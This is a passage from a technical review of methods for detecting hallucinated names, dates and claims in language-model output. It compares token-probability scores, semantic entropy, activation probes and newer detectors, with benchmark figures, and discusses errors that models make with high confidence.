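Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on English biographies of 100 famous people written by each of four models, all since replaced by newer ones. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia, labelled the claims. CCP's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.71, which was 0.04 to 0.07 higher than that of the product of the raw probabilities. When people labelled 100 claims from Vicuna 13B, one of the four models, CCP scored 0.78, the raw product 0.67 and FactScore 0.72. This suggests that errors in the automatic labels may have lowered CCP's earlier scores, although 100 claims is a small sample.

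The researchers also tried other ways of combining the words' CCP values. The product had an AUROC of 0.66, the mean and geometric mean 0.65, and the minimum 0.64. These differences are within the margin of error, but the minimum did clearly worse on a measure that gives more weight to precision. These results don't show which rule is best for raw probabilities, because CCP has already removed many of the harmless low values that distort a product.

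CCP needs the alternatives to each token, and some providers limit how many they supply. Using five alternatives instead of ten reduced the AUROC by 0.02, and there was little gain beyond eight. The lowest AUROC, 0.58, was for GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI supplied only five. CCP also depends on how well the first step works, and about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13B did not match the original text. The NLI model can also cause errors. When given the whole sentence up to the word instead of only the relevant claim, it labelled too many alternatives as having the same meaning, and the AUROC fell by 0.07.

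Estimates of the extra computing time vary widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an increase of 8%, or 3% with a smaller NLI model, but did not include the time needed to split the answer into claims. *Kernel Token Contradiction* reports that NLI models can take longer to run than the chatbot takes to write the answer. It also reports that they work less well in other languages because their training data is in English.

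*Kernel Token Contradiction* replaces the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia. The method treats two tokens as contradictory if they often have the same neighbours, because they can then probably take each other's place in a sentence. In one of its examples, a chatbot writes a price of $1,699, with "499" as a likely alternative to "699". The method treats these two numbers as contradictory because they have similar neighbours, but it does not do so for "an" and "the", whose neighbours differ.

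The method then calculates a modified entropy. If all the likely tokens contradict each other, the result equals the ordinary entropy, so the "16" in the invented birth year would score 1.20. If none do, it is close to zero, however evenly the probability is spread. Synonyms could be mistaken for contradictions, since they also tend to have similar neighbours. In a check on 100 pairs, however, synonyms scored as much less contradictory by these counts than other related words.

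Across 16 models and four European languages, CCP was slightly better overall, but the new method was at least 8.2 times faster and did not need a graphics processor. The new method was also more precise when it flagged only the most suspicious claims. At these strict thresholds, which caught at most 20% of the errors, an average of 78% of its warnings were correct, compared with 69% for CCP.

### Passing on doubt from earlier tokens

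CCP corrects misleadingly low probabilities, but a probability can also be misleadingly high because the chatbot is repeating its own mistake. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues examined, a model falsely wrote that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto had competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The model gave "2012" a much higher probability when it repeated the year two sentences later.

Their method, called Focus, gives each keyword token a basic score:

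$$h_j = -\log p_j + 2^{H_j}$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy in bits, and $2^{H_j}$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. The lowest possible score is 1, for a token with a probability of 1. The "16" in the birth year scores 0.89 + 3.33, or about 4.2.

Focus then adds a penalty based on attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The penalty is 0.9 times the attention-weighted average score of the earlier keywords. Suppose the chatbot repeats the "16" later with a probability of almost 1, giving it a basic score of 1.0. If 70% of the attention to earlier keywords goes to the first "16" and the rest goes to keywords that score 1.0, the average is 3.24. The repeated token's final score is then 1.0 + 0.9 × 3.24, or about 3.9, which is almost as high as the score of the first "16".

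To deal with harmless low probabilities, Focus inserts the type of each name or date into the text before scoring it. In the gymnast example, a label marks that a date comes next, and the probability of "West" falls to 0.03. These labels serve a similar purpose to CCP but don't require an NLI model. Focus also raises the probabilities of rare words, because language models tend to underestimate them.

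Zhang and colleagues tested these steps on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, using the open model LLaMA 30B to calculate the probabilities. They measured how closely each passage's score correlated with human judgements of its accuracy. The correlation was 0.51 with all tokens, 0.56 with keywords only and 0.59 after adding the penalty. Most of the improvement came from inserting the types, which removed competition between different kinds of continuation and raised the correlation to 0.77. The adjustment for rare words added less than 0.01. By comparison, the mean and maximum of GPT-3's own negative logprobs had correlations of 0.57 and 0.58.

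The type labels also made serious errors harder to distinguish from minor ones. The average score fell from 15.0 to 4.1 for sentences with major inaccuracies and from 9.7 to 3.8 for sentences with minor ones.

In the test by Yeh and colleagues, Focus had an AUROC of 0.78, while raw probability, entropy and CCP each had 0.57. Part of this lead probably arises because the test counts neutral words like "he" and "on" as true, and Focus gives such words a score of zero. Focus still flagged many correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". Its false positive rate also rose towards the end of sentences, which suggests that the penalty sometimes carries over to correct words.

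Focus needs the full probability distribution and the attention weights, so it cannot run on the few logprobs that a commercial provider returns. *Kernel Token Contradiction* calls it impractical even with an open model, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not expose the attention weights. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* describes a later method that also combines attention with token confidence. It uses only the parts of the network with informative attention patterns and adds less than 1% to the computation. But it produces one score for the whole output, so it does not show which name or date is wrong.

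### Averaging entropy over an answer

For a short answer, one score may be enough. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, average the entropy over every token in the answer:

$$\text{EPR} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$$

Here $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the k-th most probable token at step j, and K is the number of alternatives that the provider returns. The alternatives it leaves out matter little, since in a sample of 180,000 tokens from one model, the ten most probable tokens typically had more than 99.99% of the total probability.

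Temperature also affects the entropy production rate (EPR) less than one might expect. OpenAI's programming interface and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, usually return logprobs computed at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature they use to pick the tokens. Reducing the sampling temperature to 0.6 changed the AUROC of the researchers' detector by less than 0.01 on the one model they tested.

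EPR averages entropy over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide a doubtful date in a longer answer. The "16" has an entropy of 1.74 bits and the "18" has 0.08. If the answer has 18 other tokens with 0.10 bits each, its EPR is 0.18. A correct answer with more varied wording and an average of 0.25 bits would look more suspicious.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, address this by combining an answer's mean token entropy with its maximum. They collect the entropies of all the tokens in a set of correct answers, which serve as reference tokens. For a new answer, they find the share of reference tokens with entropies at or below the answer's mean, and the share at or below its maximum. The score is the geometric mean of the two shares. If the chatbot's whole answer is "1816", its mean entropy is 0.63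 and its maximum is 1.20, in the units of the earlier table. If 80% of the reference tokens are at or below the mean and 95% are at or below the maximum, the score is 0.87.

The researchers tested this method on eight sets of questions and ten models, including GPT-4.1. It performed best among methods that need only one answer and its logprobs, and about as well as methods that sample several answers. Its usefulness for long text is less clear, because the maximum becomes less informative as an answer grows. If 5% of the tokens in correct text have an entropy above 1.20, and the tokens are independent (as the paper assumes), a correct answer of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing at least one such token.

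### Classifiers trained on probability features

Instead of choosing one formula, researchers can calculate several scores and train a classifier to weigh them. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, used four features:

- the minimum token probability;
- the mean token probability;
- the largest gap between the most probable token and the token in the text;
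- the smallest gap between the most and least probable tokens at any step.

For "1816", these are 0.41, 0.70, 0 and about 0.41. The third feature is 0 because the chatbot wrote the most probable token both times. This feature is more useful when the probabilities come from a second model, which might have given a different token the highest probability. Quevedo and colleagues fed the finished text to such a model one token at a time and recorded the probability it gave to each.

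Some of their results look too good. On HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct and hallucinated texts, the classifier reached 98% accuracy on summaries with probabilities from the open model GPT-J, and 99% without the source article. No detector can judge whether a summary is faithful to an article without seeing the article, so the classifier must have used some other difference between the correct and hallucinated summaries. The researchers suggest that the way the benchmark was produced left a pattern in the probabilities. On a different collection of true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, their method did worse than the existing baseline.

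A fairer test is to train a classifier on answers that a chatbot wrote without being asked to make mistakes, then try it on different questions. Moslonka and colleagues did this with Quevedo's method and their own classifier, WEPR, which gives separate weights to the entropy contributions of the most probable token, the second most probable and so on. WEPR uses both the average and the highest value of each contribution over the answer. The researchers trained both classifiers on TriviaQA and tested them on new TriviaQA questions and on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

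| Method | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| EPR, no training | 0.75–0.81 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Quevedo's features | 0.79–0.86 | 0.63–0.72 |
| WEPR | 0.82–0.86 | 0.65–0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten extra answers | 0.70–0.81 | 0.59–0.66 |

Training helped on both sets, but every method, including the two that had no training, did much worse on WebQuestions. The new questions were therefore harder for detectors in general, and learning the peculiarities of TriviaQA does not fully explain the classifiers' drop.

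WEPR needs only the top 10 or so log-probabilities and takes about 80 microseconds per answer, so it can score each token while the chatbot is writing. The researchers warn that these token scores sometimes flag choices of style, especially at the start of an answer, and that the method misses errors the model states with high confidence. They tested it only on fairly short answers.

Researchers disagree about whether probabilities from a second model are a good substitute for the chatbot's own. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a second model's probabilities give a distorted picture, because that model might have written something quite different. Zhang and colleagues assume that a sufficiently capable model will give a false statement a low probability no matter which model wrote it. Quevedo and colleagues tested sentences from six open models and found that a different model often did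 as well as, or better than, the one that had written the sentence. Using a larger second model does not reliably improve the results. Yeh and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of six model families and usually found a difference of less than 0.01.

Classifiers can also combine probabilities with information from inside the network. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) multiplies each token's internal activations by a factor based on an uncertainty score, such as the token's probability, and trains a detector on the result. This requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a chatbot generally do not provide.

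## How accurately the signal finds errors in short and long answers

Token probabilities find errors better in short answers than in long ones. When a chatbot answers a factual question in a few words, their AUROC is usually between 0.65 and 0.9. For the names, dates and numbers in an answer of several paragraphs, it is usually between 0.55 and 0.75. Part of this gap comes from how researchers choose test questions.

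The usual baseline for these figures is semantic entropy, which has the chatbot answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. This takes far more computation than reading token probabilities, so the comparison shows whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present a method for detecting what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if asked the same question again. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

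1. The chatbot answers the question ten times, choosing its tokens by sampling so that the answers can differ.
2. A language model or an NLI classifier compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other.
3. The system works out the probability of each group from the probabilities of the answers in it. A simpler version, for chatbots that don't reveal probabilities, uses the share of the ten answers that fall into the group.
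4. It calculates the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If five of ten answers give a painter's birth year as 1816, four give 1815 and one gives 1814, the semantic entropy is 0.94. If all ten give 1816 in different wordings, the semantic entropy is 0. Counting each wording as a separate answer would instead give an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

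Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems, using models such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon that newer ones have since replaced. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the word sequences without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different set.

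The method can group answers incorrectly. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these into different groups and wrongly treated the answer as doubtful. It also cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then 0.

The answers in these tests were full sentences, averaging 96 characters. A sentence can be reworded in many ways, and grouping solves that problem. The results therefore apply less to a system that looks only at the tokens of a name or a date, which have little room for rewording.

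The price is ten extra answers and a large number of comparisons. Comparing ten answers in pairs, in both directions, takes 90 judgements.

### Short answers

For short answers, most of the information in those extra samples may already be present in the first token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take a single answer, written by greedy decoding, and find its first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They then calculate a confidence score from the 100 most probable candidates for that token:

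$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here H is the entropy over the candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and K is 100. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

The first token of a short answer usually commits the model to a particular name. When asked who wrote a book, an uncertain model spreads its probability over the first tokens of several authors' names. Sampling ten answers only estimates these probabilities, which the model has already computed exactly.

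The score depends on which token the model is uncertain about. In the earlier example of a year written as "18" and "16", the first token has a probability of 0.99, so $\phi_{\text{first}}$ is 0.99 and the answer looks safe. If the model wrote the whole year as one token, with the same four candidates at probabilities of 0.41, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.09, $\phi_{\text{first}}$ would be 0.74.

Gabriel and Wang tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The researchers used a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, to check the answers against the accepted ones. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the original. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the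 three models.

| Score | Answers needed | PopQA | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence has a small lead over agreement in meaning. The lead was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. But first-token confidence requires only about one eleventh as much text generation, and no grouping of answers by meaning. The two signals also overlap heavily, with an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021.

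The difference between first-token confidence and first-word agreement is more informative. Both measures use only the start of an answer, but agreement across ten samples gives a rough estimate of the probabilities, and it scored 0.068 lower.

Gabriel and Wang also checked whether the score merely reflects answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. On PopQA, the correlation with length almost vanished after they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models.

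The study covers only short answers in English from three fairly small models. Gabriel and Wang warn that the results may not hold for long text, larger models or questions answered with retrieved documents. They also do not expect the score to catch falsehoods that the model gives a high probability. Their comparison leaves out simpler scores, such as the probability of the whole answer.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, compares 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 sets of tasks. Eight of the sets are question answering, including multiple choice, trivia and questions about a supplied passage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The table gives the average AUROC on these eight sets for four of the detectors. Semantic entropy uses five samples here, and self-evaluation is a version of P(True). SAPLMA is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's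 activations.

| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models, though semantic entropy used only five samples, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used. Both methods scored lower on the two newer models, both Qwen3, so newer chatbots may not reach an AUROC of 0.8. On those two models, asking the model whether the answer was true worked better than either method.

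SAPLMA did best or tied for best in every row, but Li and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on 60% of each question set and testing it on questions from the same set. Perplexity needs no training. Some other methods that read the network's activations did worse than perplexity, so reading activations does not guarantee better error detection.

The single-answer score of Villani and colleagues, described earlier, also performed about as well as sampling methods. So for short factual answers, there is little reason to use the extra computation that semantic entropy requires when token probabilities are available.

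### Names and dates in long answers

Obeso and colleagues made the most thorough comparison on long answers. They began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, covering medicine, law, biographies and academic citations. They also instructed the models to give as many specific details as possible, which makes errors more likely than in ordinary use.

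Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer. It labelled each item "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted both of the last two as errors, so a true but obscure detail could count as an error if the search failed to confirm it. When a person checked 50 of the items independently, 84% of the labels matched. In the test with planted errors described earlier, the labeller found about four fifths of the errors and wrongly flagged about one sixth of the correct items.

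The researchers used these labels to train probes. The simpler kind, a linear probe, reads the activations at one layer near the end of the network and calculates a score for each token:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at token i, and $\mathbf{w}$ and b are numbers learned in training. The function σ turns the result into an estimated probability that the token belongs to an error. The calculation takes almost no time because the network has already produced the activations.

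A labelled span is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. Training therefore begins by comparing the probe's score for every token with that token's label, then gradually shifts to comparing only the highest score in each span. The probe can then do well by giving a high score to the wrong digits alone.

The stronger kind of probe also adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that change how the network processes text and can alter what the chatbot writes. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, the LoRA probe cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU academic questions from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

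The researchers compared the probes with token probability, token entropy and semantic entropy. Methods that score tokens gave each name or date the score of its most suspect token. For semantic entropy, the researchers cut the answer off just before each name or date, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. An answer with 50 names and dates would need 500 extra continuations.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the AUROC and the share of errors caught when the method wrongly flags 10% of correct items. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

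| Method | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.81, 50% | 0.71, 30% | 0.64, 24% |
| Highest token entropy | 0.84, 55% | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81, 55% | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.95, 86% | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98, 95% | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% |

Semantic entropy was no better than token entropy by AUROC, although it caught more errors on LongFact at a 10% false positive rate. The probes performed much better than all three measures, and their performance dropped much less from short to long answers.

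On LongFact, linear probes trained only on the short answers in TriviaQA had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text, however many trivia questions the researchers used. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long text had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. Labels for long text are much more expensive, but a probe for one model worked almost as well when the researchers trained it on another model's labelled answers.

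Probes also worked on text that a different model had written, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for their own model's text. In those cases they cannot be measuring the writing model's uncertainty, so it is hard to say what they detect. They may draw on facts stored in the model that reads the text, which would explain why probes on larger models did better. They may also have learned which kinds of details tend to be false, but they can't be relying on broad categories alone, because the probes for Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well within each type of item, such as dates or people.

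### Why long text weakens the signal

The drop from 0.84 to 0.71 for token entropy overstates the effect of length. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This removed the questions it got right only some of the time, which are harder for any detector to classify.

For Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 on the filtered TriviaQA questions, while Gabriel and Wang measured 0.79 on an unfiltered sample with their first-token score. The filtering probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also scored and judged the answers differently. Compared with 0.79, the model's AUROC was modestly lower on LongFact (0.74) and lower still on HealthBench (0.67).

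Length does seem to cause some of the decline, because a question usually determines what a short answer is about but leaves open what each sentence of a long answer will cover. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem when they tried to apply semantic entropy to biographies. If the chatbot rewrote a sentence from the same starting point, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The sentences would differ in meaning only because either fact could come first. A token probability also mixes uncertainty about which fact to mention with uncertainty about whether the fact is correct. In the gymnast example, "born in" could have been followed by a year or a town.

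To check long answers, Farquhar and colleagues used a language model to split each biography into claims and write short questions that each claim would answer. The chatbot then answered each question three times, and they calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs several new answers for every claim and doesn't use the chatbot's token probabilities for the original text.

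A long answer also gives the chatbot more chances to repeat its own mistakes and assign them high probability, as it did with the gymnast's false Olympic year. The items in long answers are also long. In one test set, the median span that the labeller marked had 5 tokens, and a tenth of the spans had 13 or more. A longer span is more likely to contain a harmless but improbable token.

Errors in the labels probably lower the measured accuracy too. In the planted-error test, mistakes that the labeller overlooked received no label, so they are not scored, but correct items that it marked as false are. If 40% of the scored items are really false, and the labeller wrongly flags 15.8% of the rest, about a fifth of the items labelled as errors are correct. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.84 would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.77, assuming the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's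 scores.

By the same arithmetic, even a perfect detector would score only 0.90, the same as the best probe on LongFact. Either the labels are more accurate than the planted errors suggest, or the probe has learned to predict some of the labeller's mistakes as well as real errors. Token entropy isn't trained on the labels, so it can't pick up those mistakes, and the probe's real lead over it may be somewhat smaller than the table implies.

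Methods that don't use token probabilities are also less accurate on long answers. Obeso and colleagues asked each model whether a given sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models on this task improved it only slightly.

### What this accuracy is worth in practice

On long text, the best probe catches about 70% of errors when it also flags 10% of correct items, while token entropy catches about 30% on LongFact. How useful the warnings are depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The table applies these rates to an answer with 100 names, dates and numbers.

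| | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, token entropy | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| 20 errors, best probe | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| 5 errors, token entropy | 1.5 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 5 errors, best probe | 3.5 | 9.5 | 27% |

If only 5 of the 100 items are false, about six in seven warnings from token entropy will be false alarms, and a reader who checks them all will still miss most of the errors. The best probe does better, but nearly three quarters of its warnings are false alarms.

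Obeso and colleagues also tested the probe as an automatic check on answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The probe scored each token as the model wrote it. If any score exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, the outcome changed as follows:

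| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The system removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. The researchers consider this too great a loss of right answers for practical use. The false alarm rate is also much higher than the 10% at which they compared the detectors on long text, which shows that the threshold has to be reset for each kind of question. Stopping at any suspicious token, rather than only at names and dates, may have made false alarms more common.

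The other four models followed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, which already declined to answer about 90% of the questions, went from 19.7% to 48.8% accuracy but answered only 2.2% of them. Qwen2.5 7B reached only 11.3% because so few of its original answers were correct, and abstaining can remove errors but not supply missing facts.

The test used a probe rather than token probabilities. Obeso and colleagues did not report the same test with token entropy, which would probably have given a worse trade-off because its AUROC on TriviaQA was lower.

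### Newer detectors that score every token

Several later detectors also score each token. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns in the activations, and reports better detection of false names and dates. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines log-probabilities with the text and the outputs of an NLI model. It notes that activation probes perform worse when they classify each token than when they classify a whole answer.

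TokenHD, the detector in Min, Pang and colleagues' *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), looks for errors in reasoning rather than false statements about the world. They argue that search tools can largely deal with factual errors, while calculation mistakes are harder to find. TokenHD is a separate model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It reads a problem and a finished solution and scores each token of the solution, so it doesn't need the chatbot's probabilities or activations.

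To train it, the researchers had four other models mark the mistakes in about 49,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They gave more weight to the models whose marks agreed best with those of stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the test solutions, and GPT-5 and o3 labeled them.

On four sets of mathematics problems, the largest version had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90 for individual tokens in incorrect solutions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 64 and 69 out of 100. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out an analysis first, scored between 68 and 76, and GPT-4.1 scored between 47 and 56.

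TokenHD was less reliable on unfamiliar text. Its F1 on one set of mathematics problems fell from 65 to 41 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions. It scored 49 on a set of programming problems, and 74 once its training data included code.

Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with other models that check solutions, but not with token probability. The closest evidence comes from Obeso and colleagues, who scored whole solutions to mathematics problems. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 for Llama 3.3 70B, and their LoRA probe had 0.88 for both. The two studies measured different things, so these numbers do not show whether TokenHD beats token entropy.

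Showing a model where its mistakes were helped it correct them only slightly. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to correct its own failed solutions. It succeeded 16.9% of the time when told only that the answer was wrong, and 19.9% of the time when TokenHD marked the suspicious parts. Marking the true errors raised this to 20.3%, so a better detector would have made almost no difference.

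The detector PoP does have a direct comparison with token probability. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, starts from the fact that a network processes each token through a series of layers. PoP measures how far the activations change direction between one layer and the next:

$$\delta^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\left(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}, \mathbf{h}^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ is the list of activations at layer l. The value is 0 if the activations point in the same direction at both layers and grows as their directions diverge. A small trained network combines these values with a summary of the activations to produce a score for each token and for the whole answer.

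With Llama 3 8B, Badu measured the following AUROCs for whole answers on TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.542 | 0.521 |
| Perplexity | 0.561 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.741 | 0.728 |
| PoP | 0.755 | 0.746 |

PoP clearly beat token entropy and perplexity on the same data. Its lead over semantic entropy on TruthfulQA means little, because the test set was 15% of the 817 questions, or only about 120. Its advantage in speed is much clearer, since PoP added 1.2% to the time per token, while semantic entropy multiplied it by five.

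For individual tokens in false names and similar items, PoP had a precision of 71.8% and a recall of 68.4%. Badu did not test PoP on long documents. The token entropy results on TruthfulQA do not represent its performance on ordinary questions, where other studies found much higher figures, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model can repeat with high confidence.

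## False statements made with high confidence

A model sometimes gives every token of a wrong name or date a high probability, so the token probabilities do not reveal the error. Post-training makes these confident errors more common by raising token probabilities, but base models make them too. These errors can occur when the training text repeats a falsehood, when a question is strongly associated with the wrong answer, or when the wording of a prompt causes a model to give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

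### Falsehoods that are common in the training text

During pretraining, a language model learns to assign a high probability to misconceptions that many people have written down. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls the resulting false statements imitative falsehoods. *AI Deception* (2023) gives the example "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis". Better training can make the problem worse, because the model then matches its training text more closely.

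Bang and colleagues explain that in one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the option with the highest log-probability counts as the model's answer. Every mistake on that version therefore means the model assigned a false option a higher log-probability than the true one.

The rate of confident errors also depends on whether the false answers in the training data agree. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions about fictional entities, so that earlier knowledge could not interfere, and mixed in false answers. They counted an error as confident if its probability exceeded the average for the model's correct answers. As they added more false answers, confident errors increased faster when the false answers were concentrated on the same alternatives than when they were scattered.

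### Associations with the wrong answer

A model can also make a confident error when nothing in its training text is false. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

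Wang and colleagues attribute the error to how often the terms occur together in Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both terms by the number that mention at least one. The result for "computer scientist" was 0.0785 with the Association for Computing Machinery and 0.0099 with the American Academy. The profession may have led the model to the wrong society.

To test this explanation, the researchers invented 20,000 people and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. They controlled how often a surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. If a surname determines birthplace 90% of the time, a model minimizes its pretraining loss on an unfamiliar person with that surname by giving the usual city a probability of about 0.9. This can be as high as the probability it gives to a fact it has learned.

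The researchers then asked about the birthplaces of people from the training text and of people they had made up by changing a middle name. As the link between surname and birthplace grew stronger, perplexity, entropy and linear probes became much worse at telling the two groups apart. The made-up people had no birthplace, so every answer about them counted as a hallucination, but about 90% of the guesses would have been right for real people who followed the same pattern. The high probability is a reasonable estimate for the group, but it does not show whether the model has any information about the individual.

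The pattern also appeared in larger models. Wang and colleagues took answers to SimpleQA questions from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B and sorted them into five groups by how often the names in the question and answer occurred together. In the group with the strongest association, most detectors did barely better than chance. For GPT-5, the researchers could measure only its stated confidence and how often ten answers agreed. Both rose with the strength of the association.

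### Prompts that lead a model away from a known answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident wrong answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

1. **Check what the model knows.** The model answers a question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt includes three solved examples. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six attempts match the accepted one exactly.
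2. **Change the prompt.** The researchers ask the same question after a new introduction and one solved example. In the "child" version, someone asks for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" version, a weaker student takes a test that requires only half marks to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. A wrong answer now counts as an error despite knowledge.
3. **Measure certainty.** The researchers use the probability of the answer's first token, after skipping openings such as "The answer is". They also try the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.
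4. **Set a threshold.** They choose the value that puts the fewest answers on the wrong side:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( N_{\text{errors above } t} + N_{\text{correct below } t} \right)$$

The last step uses equal numbers of errors and correct answers. With the natural mix, correct answers would outnumber the errors and the threshold would be lower, so more errors would count as certain.

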